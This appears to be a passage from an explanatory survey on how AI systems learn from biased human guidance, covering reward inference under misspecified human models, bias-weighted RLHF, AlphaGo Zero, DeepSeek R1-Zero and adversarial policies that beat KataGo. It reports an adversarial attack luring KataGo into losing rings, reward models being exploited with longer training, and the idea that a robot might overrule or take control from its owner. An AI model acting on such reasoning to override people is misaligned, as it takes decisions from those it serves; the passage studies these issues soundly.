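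The demonstrators were programs that moved around a grid with seven rewarded or penalised squares. One planned perfectly. Of the other five, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident, one was underconfident, and two were tempted by nearby rewards in different ways. The researchers also tested a noisy version of each. A neural network learned to imitate a demonstrator's planning, and the system then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an agent earned by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over six demonstrators in each column.

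| Learner's model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learns from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learns from a near-optimal starting point | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planning calculation, assumes near-optimal planning | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was safer than assuming one, since each fixed assumption did badly on one group. Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit is small compared with the loss from replacing an exact calculation with a network. The table supports this conclusion for demonstrators without noise, but with noise the exact calculation did much worse. A version that allowed for noise might have done better.

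Without the near-optimal starting point, the inferred rewards earned only between −4% and 3% of the maximum. Yet one version without it predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves on new grids 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version with it. The exact calculation inferred this demonstrator's rewards best but predicted only 26% of its moves. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers all three prediction rates. Still, the results confirm Armstrong and Mindermann's point that a learner can predict behaviour well and be wrong about the values behind it.

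### When a known bias helps

A bias can even make a person's values easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver stuck behind a slower car. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two other cars whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver merges if she doesn't care much about speed but swerves off the road to overtake if she does, so a learner can infer her preference from her action.

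In a driving simulation, the learner had to identify which of four reward functions a simulated driver had. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the learner gave the true one a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. When the driver planned three steps ahead, the probability was about 50%. In smaller simulated tasks from the same study, all but one of the biases tested could improve the inference, given enough data. However, the study compared each bias at its most informative strength, so the results don't show that people's biases help at their usual strength.

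These gains require the learner to know the bias. When it wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its inference could be worse than making none. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she doesn't notice a larger one further away. A learner that assumes she considered both will conclude that she values the small one nearly as much as the large one. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

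### How small errors in the model can become large errors in the reward

No model of a person will ever be exact, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. When actions vary continuously, as with steering, they could always construct a hypothetical person who differs only slightly from the model but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. Their construction places the difference at exactly the actions the learner observed, which is unlikely in practice.

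They also proved a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

Here c is a positive constant that depends on how behaviour responds to the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. The result assumes that a single reward fits the data best. It also assumes, roughly, that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this second condition.

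In their experiments, more accurate models of the teacher led to more accurate inferred rewards. One test used ten people's attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved as the researchers made its model of them more realistic.

Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They proved that the usual models can't guarantee an approximately correct reward if the assumed discount factor or effects of actions are even slightly wrong. For the noisy models, small errors in the observed behaviour also rule out this guarantee.

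The ambiguity about potentials helps explain why. Suppose the owner's discount factor is 0.90, but the robot assumes 0.91. The robot can't rule out, from her behaviour, a reward in which holding a plate has a potential of 1,000. Under the assumed factor, picking the plate up gains 0.91 × 1,000 = 910 points, and putting it back a step later loses 1,000, discounted to 910, so the two cancel. But if the robot later plans with her real discount factor, the loss is discounted to 900. The robot then gains 10 points each time it picks up the plate and puts it back, or 10,000 if the potential is a million.

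The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate wanted a guarantee for every possible reward function, and Hong and colleagues' constructed person also shows how badly inference can fail in the worst case. The encouraging result depends on extra conditions and concerns the average error. In the experiments, the learner had to find only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the reward could not include a hidden potential of 1,000. Chan and colleagues' worst results came from using the wrong type of model, not from a slight error in the right one.

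Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by squared distance, because numerically close rewards can lead to opposite behaviour. They suggest that restricting which rewards a learner considers might avoid some of the failures, but the true reward must still be among them.

The person may also change while the learner is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the preferences of people who are still learning a task. It proves guarantees for some methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

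### Giving less weight to judgements that look biased

Skalse and Abate note that one error is harmless. If the learner assumes the wrong β but the same β applies to every choice, it gets only the scale of the rewards wrong. This changes if some judgements are more reliable than others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every comparison its own β:

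1. A language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice.
2. A formula turns this estimate into a β between 0 and 1.
3. The rest is ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model learns with a lower β from choices that look biased.

The formula in the second step is

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which β is 0.5, and k sets how sharply β falls around that point.

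In a well-known question, Linda is a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every bank teller who is active in the movement is also a bank teller. Suppose three of four raters make this mistake, and the judge gives their choices a D of 0.8 and the correct choice a D of 0.2. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, β is 0.05 for the mistaken choices and 0.95 for the correct one. The best fit then scores the correct answer about 2.6 points higher than the mistaken one. With a fixed β, the correct answer would score lower whatever the value of β, by 1.1 points at β = 1 and by 11 points at β = 0.1.

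Horter and colleagues tested this on CogBias and BRU, two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to elicit cognitive biases. In the training data, the biased answer was preferred three times out of four. The table shows how often the trained models chose the correct answer.

| Training | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| β adjusted for each comparison | 67.6% | 49.2% |
| Fixed or random β | about 1.7% | about 9–10% |

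Before this training, the model got 42.4% right on CogBias, so the method improved the model as well as limiting the damage from biased labels. On BRU, the method raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points over the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions this gain was not statistically significant.

The researchers simulated the biased labels by marking the biased answer as preferred, so real raters' errors may be harder to recognise. Each question also had an answer they could treat as correct, and they used such answers to choose k and θ. Developers often have no such answers for ordinary chatbot ratings.

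The judge can be biased too. On CogBias, it was consistently wrong about some types of bias, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to identify those types and reverse its answers on them. It then identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time. The method's gain over training with a fixed β was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but at most 1 point for the four types on which it was less than 55% accurate. When the researchers added random errors to the judge's estimates, the adjusted values of β still did more good than harm. This doesn't test what happens if the judge shares a bias with the raters and therefore treats their mistakes as correct.

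### Biases that require an intervention

A learner may be able to test for a bias by changing what the person experiences. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose the robot's owner chooses a dishwasher programme each evening. One programme cleans the dishes 80% of the time, but she mistakes a quarter of the clean loads for dirty ones. In general,

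perceived success rate = u × true success rate + v × (1 − true success rate)

where u is the chance that she sees a success as a success, and v the chance that she sees a failure as one. With u = 0.75 and v = 0, she perceives a success rate of 60%. She therefore makes the same choices, with the same probabilities, as an unbiased person whose programme really works 60% of the time. If the robot doesn't know how well the programmes work, no record of her choices can show which of the two she is.

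Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. An owner who trusts a programme may overlook its failures. If the robot makes that programme fail repeatedly, an unbiased owner will switch to another, while a strongly biased owner will keep using it. In simulations, an observer needed 16 rounds to classify about 95% of users correctly when it could force the user to keep choosing the same option, and 27 when it had to wait for the user to choose it. The 95% figure assumes that both types of user are equally common.

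The proof that observation fails and the proof that intervention works concern different biases. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias. Forced failures don't reveal the first owner's bias, because with v = 0 she sees every failure correctly, as an unbiased person would. The simulated users followed known rules, but real people may not. The researchers add that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, that systems should never fabricate outcomes, and that identifying a bias doesn't correct it.

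### Correcting an error or overruling a value

The laws of probability determine the right answer to the Linda question, so a system that corrects the mistake doesn't overrule anything the rater values. Other cases are less clear. BRU includes questions about the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue a failing project because of what they have already invested. But someone may continue because she promised a colleague she would. The people who turned down money rather than accept unfair offers while training an AI may also have been expressing a value. A judge that treats lost money as a sign of bias would give their choices less weight.

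Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. They assume that people have true preferences that a bias can hide, and they defend their method on the grounds that it targets biases psychologists have long studied. The method never counts a choice as its opposite, since β stays above 0, but in the example above it still lets one rater outweigh three. That is reasonable when the question is about probability, but much harder to justify if the raters want different things.

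A robot can sometimes tell a person's mistakes from her values by giving her the relevant facts and letting her choose again. If the owner puts the glasses away when the robot reminds her, she had probably forgotten them. If she still leaves them out, the robot has more reason to think she wants them there. Her second choice isn't decisive, though, because the way the robot presents the facts can affect it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one side.

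They also point out that even a robot that correctly understood someone's values could have a reason to overrule her. If she is bad at getting what she wants, the robot may get her more of it by taking control away from her. Their mathematical framework doesn't yet represent self-determination, so a robot that maximised her inferred reward would ignore her wish to decide for herself unless the reward included it.

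## Does less human guidance mean less bias?

Correcting for a teacher's bias requires an accurate model of the teacher, which is hard to build. A simpler approach is to use less guidance. An agent that never sees a demonstration can't copy the demonstrator's bad habits, and may find methods that no person would have shown it. The best-known evidence for this comes from a Go program and a language model.

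### A Go program that never saw a human game

In 2016, a program from the AI company DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles in the board game Go. This version, AlphaGo Lee, had started by learning to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with a randomly set network and learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle of three steps:

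1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by its network, and this search usually finds better moves than the network alone.
2. The rules determine the winner, which counts as +1, and the loser, which counts as −1.
3. The network learns to predict both the search's choice of moves and the winner, which makes the next search stronger.

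Apart from a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large, the third step minimises

loss = (actual result − predicted result)² − sum over moves of (search's probability × log of network's probability)

After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. This score exaggerates the benefit of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

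AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same kind of network and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and received some hand-designed inputs. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. But AlphaGo Master had already beaten top professionals 60–0, so starting from human games had not limited it to human-level play.

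Copying human moves alone was more limiting. The researchers trained an identical network only to predict human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences and later preferred previously unknown variations. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, conclude that the method is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Human games would have taught it some things sooner, though. It learned ladders, a capturing sequence that beginners learn early, only late in training.

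### Correct answers instead of worked examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the company DeepSeek, applied a similar idea to language models. Developers usually show a model worked solutions before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek's researchers skipped this step for their model R1-Zero. They argued that human solutions are hard to collect at scale, introduce cognitive biases and limit the model to what people can demonstrate. They also noted that people tend to leave out the steps where they check or reconsider their work.

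For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded those whose final result was correct, or whose code passed a set of tests, with a further reward for using the required format. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average human contestant's score. Words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning, although nobody had shown it solutions that contained them.

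The experiment shows that a model can learn to reason well without a separate stage of worked examples. It doesn't show that human biases disappeared, because the researchers didn't measure them. R1-Zero began as a model pretrained on web pages and e-books, which contain a lot of human reasoning. Some of those web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may also have picked up habits that OpenAI's raters had rewarded.

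This pretraining was probably essential. If all 16 answers are wrong, they earn the same reward for correctness, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time has a 93% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.2% chance.

### What people still decide

Removing the examples still leaves many other human choices. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero kept: the rules, a scoring system, a network shaped to fit the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. These choices hardly favoured one style of play over another. The reward also matched the task exactly, because the whole task is to win and the rules define winning.

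R1-Zero's designers had to choose questions whose answers a program could check. They left out mathematical proofs, which they found hard to check automatically, and used only questions in Chinese or English. A robot's designer decides even more, including the robot's body. If the gripper can't hold the stem of a wine glass, the robot will learn to leave wine glasses on the table, however freely it explores.

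R1-Zero's designers also wanted readable reasoning, but its reward didn't measure this. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it lost no reward for this as long as the final answer was correct. The researchers therefore used human guidance again for the next model, R1. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more examples in the same way, and people checked the results. R1 learned from several thousand of these examples before reinforcement learning, and later stages added about 800,000 more examples and further rewards. The table shows scores in percent.

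| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the first examples | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics contest (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |

The middle column doesn't prove that human examples harm reasoning, because that version had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. But the finished R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on two of the three reasoning tests. The change in style may have lowered those scores, though the two models differed in too many ways to be sure.

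One added reward was the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance, which the researchers accepted because people prefer readable answers. They also chose first-person reasoning because users find it engaging, but acknowledged that this style could lead people to trust the model too much. The human examples made R1 easier to read but may also have given it a new bias.

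For general questions, which have no checkable answer, the researchers used reward models. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, replaced human raters in supplying the preferences for helpfulness. The researchers still had to guard against biases familiar from human raters, so they varied the order of the answers and matched the lengths of preferred and rejected ones. They used these rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because the model could learn to exploit them with longer training. In one run, the helpfulness reward rose while performance on programming problems fell.

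### Blind spots in self-play

Even with an exact reward, an agent can make consistent errors that no teacher gave it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned by self-play, with some hand-designed inputs. The researchers trained an opponent, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo, with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself.

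The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to play far better than any human. With 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary was a poor player overall and lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounded and captured. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

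Self-play may miss such weaknesses because a program mostly practises positions that its own style produces. Suppose a certain kind of ring decides one self-play game in a million. Five million games will contain about five examples, but an opponent that has learned to build the ring can produce it in every game. More self-play would do little to correct KataGo's misjudgement of these rings, so the misjudgement is a bias rather than noise.

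KataGo's developer responded with human guidance, starting a small share of self-play games from hand-written positions that showed the attack. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences by training new adversaries against each.

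| Defence | KataGo-style program's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

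Each row involves a different adversary, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. The adversary in the first row found a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. The other adversaries used variations on the ring. These variations look very similar to a person, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next.

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes another adversary that beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 simulations and 27% at 65,536.

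Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, though they don't rule out a more general weakness of deep learning. They suggest training against a larger variety of opponents, which would broaden the agent's practice without having it copy people. Neither study tested whether training on human games would have prevented the weakness.

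Self-play agents can be fragile in smaller games too. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested five learning algorithms in seven simple environments and let an adversary remove some of the agent's actions. In one family of poker games, targeted removal did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a small version and 4.8 times as much in the largest. The agents didn't recover with further training. This attack changes what the player is allowed to do, so it is weaker evidence of a blind spot than KataGo's losses under normal rules.

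### Robots that direct their own learning

The argument for autonomy is stronger for robots in one respect, because designers can't foresee everything that will happen to them. Lippi, Mariani and colleagues (2021), in *Individual and Collective Autonomous Development*, describe a four-legged robot that damages a leg. The designer's model of its body is now wrong, and the robot needs to find out for itself how to walk on three legs. The researchers also ran a small test in which the devices in two rooms tried out their own actions, learned what each one did, and could then produce a requested condition, such as darkness.

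Lippi and colleagues also recognise that a system can't experiment freely in a city where people live, so they propose letting it learn in a simulator first. This protects the residents, but the system then learns whatever the simulator's designers assumed about them.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, make a broader proposal based on how children and animals learn. At present, experts collect the data, choose the order of training and decide when a model should learn by observation or by action. Dupoux and colleagues would replace this work with three connected parts:

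- System A learns by observing and predicts what will happen next.
- System B learns by acting and seeing the results.
- System M decides what to pay attention to, when to learn and which of the other two to use, based on signals such as surprise and uncertainty.

A second, slower process would set the starting state of Systems A and B and the fixed rules of System M. It would run many simulated lives, score each one with a fitness function, and adjust the settings to improve the score. People would still write the fitness function and build the environments, so a badly written fitness function could cause the same problems as a badly written reward. The score that might reveal the mistake would come only after a whole simulated life.

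The agent would still learn from people. Dupoux and colleagues want robots to learn by watching humans, without an operator steering the robot's arm. This would remove the limits of remote control, but a robot could copy the habits of the people it watches. System M would decide whom to trust, so its rules could add another bias, for example by favouring confident teachers.

The proposal acknowledges several risks. The more freely a system adapts, the harder it is to keep it to its intended goals, so people may need ways to inspect and override System M. Internal signals can also lead an agent astray, much as animals that evolved to reproduce can become addicted to something harmful. A robot that seeks surprise might drop glasses because the pieces scatter differently each time. People may trust humanlike machines too much, and if a machine's signals work like pain or fear, that raises questions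 about its moral status. The proposal is a blueprint without experimental results, and it describes fully autonomous learning across many tasks as probably decades away.

### What a teacher's example leaves unsaid

The main objection to the case for autonomy is that guidance conveys the intended task as well as the teacher's errors. Suppose the table-clearing robot's owner, who always walks clockwise, also never reaches across a seated guest. A robot that copies her will take her detours, but it will also avoid reaching across guests. A robot that learns only from a reward for loading dishes quickly will take the shortest route, even if that means reaching across someone. Its owner can add a penalty for this only if she thinks of it, whereas her demonstrations convey the rule without her having to state it.

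An agent therefore loses less without guidance when its reward describes more of the task. In Go, a reward based only on winning or losing is enough. R1-Zero's reward for correct answers covered most of what its designers wanted, but not readable reasoning. A simple reward for a household robot may leave out most of what its owner cares about. The table compares the errors that disappear, remain or arise when a developer removes each kind of guidance.

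| Guidance removed | Errors that disappear | Errors that remain | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons | Raters' taste for length, lists or agreement | Flaws in the reward or automatic check that replaces them | Neglect of qualities the check doesn't measure, such as readability |
| Hand-written rewards | Loopholes in those rewards | Effects of the chosen environment and body | Pursuit of internal signals, such as surprise, at the expense of the task |
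| Lists of goals | Gaps in the list | Gaps in how the agent can describe a goal | Practice on goals that nobody wants |
| Demonstrations | The demonstrator's habits and mistakes, and misleading camera angles | Flaws in the reward and environment | Methods people would reject, and blind spots outside the agent's own practice |
| Human success labels | Labellers' mistakes | Flaws in the automatic detector that takes over | Tricks that a person would have noticed |
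| Pretrained modules | Stereotypes and omissions from the pretraining data | Gaps in the agent's own experience | Failures in surroundings that only the pretraining had covered |
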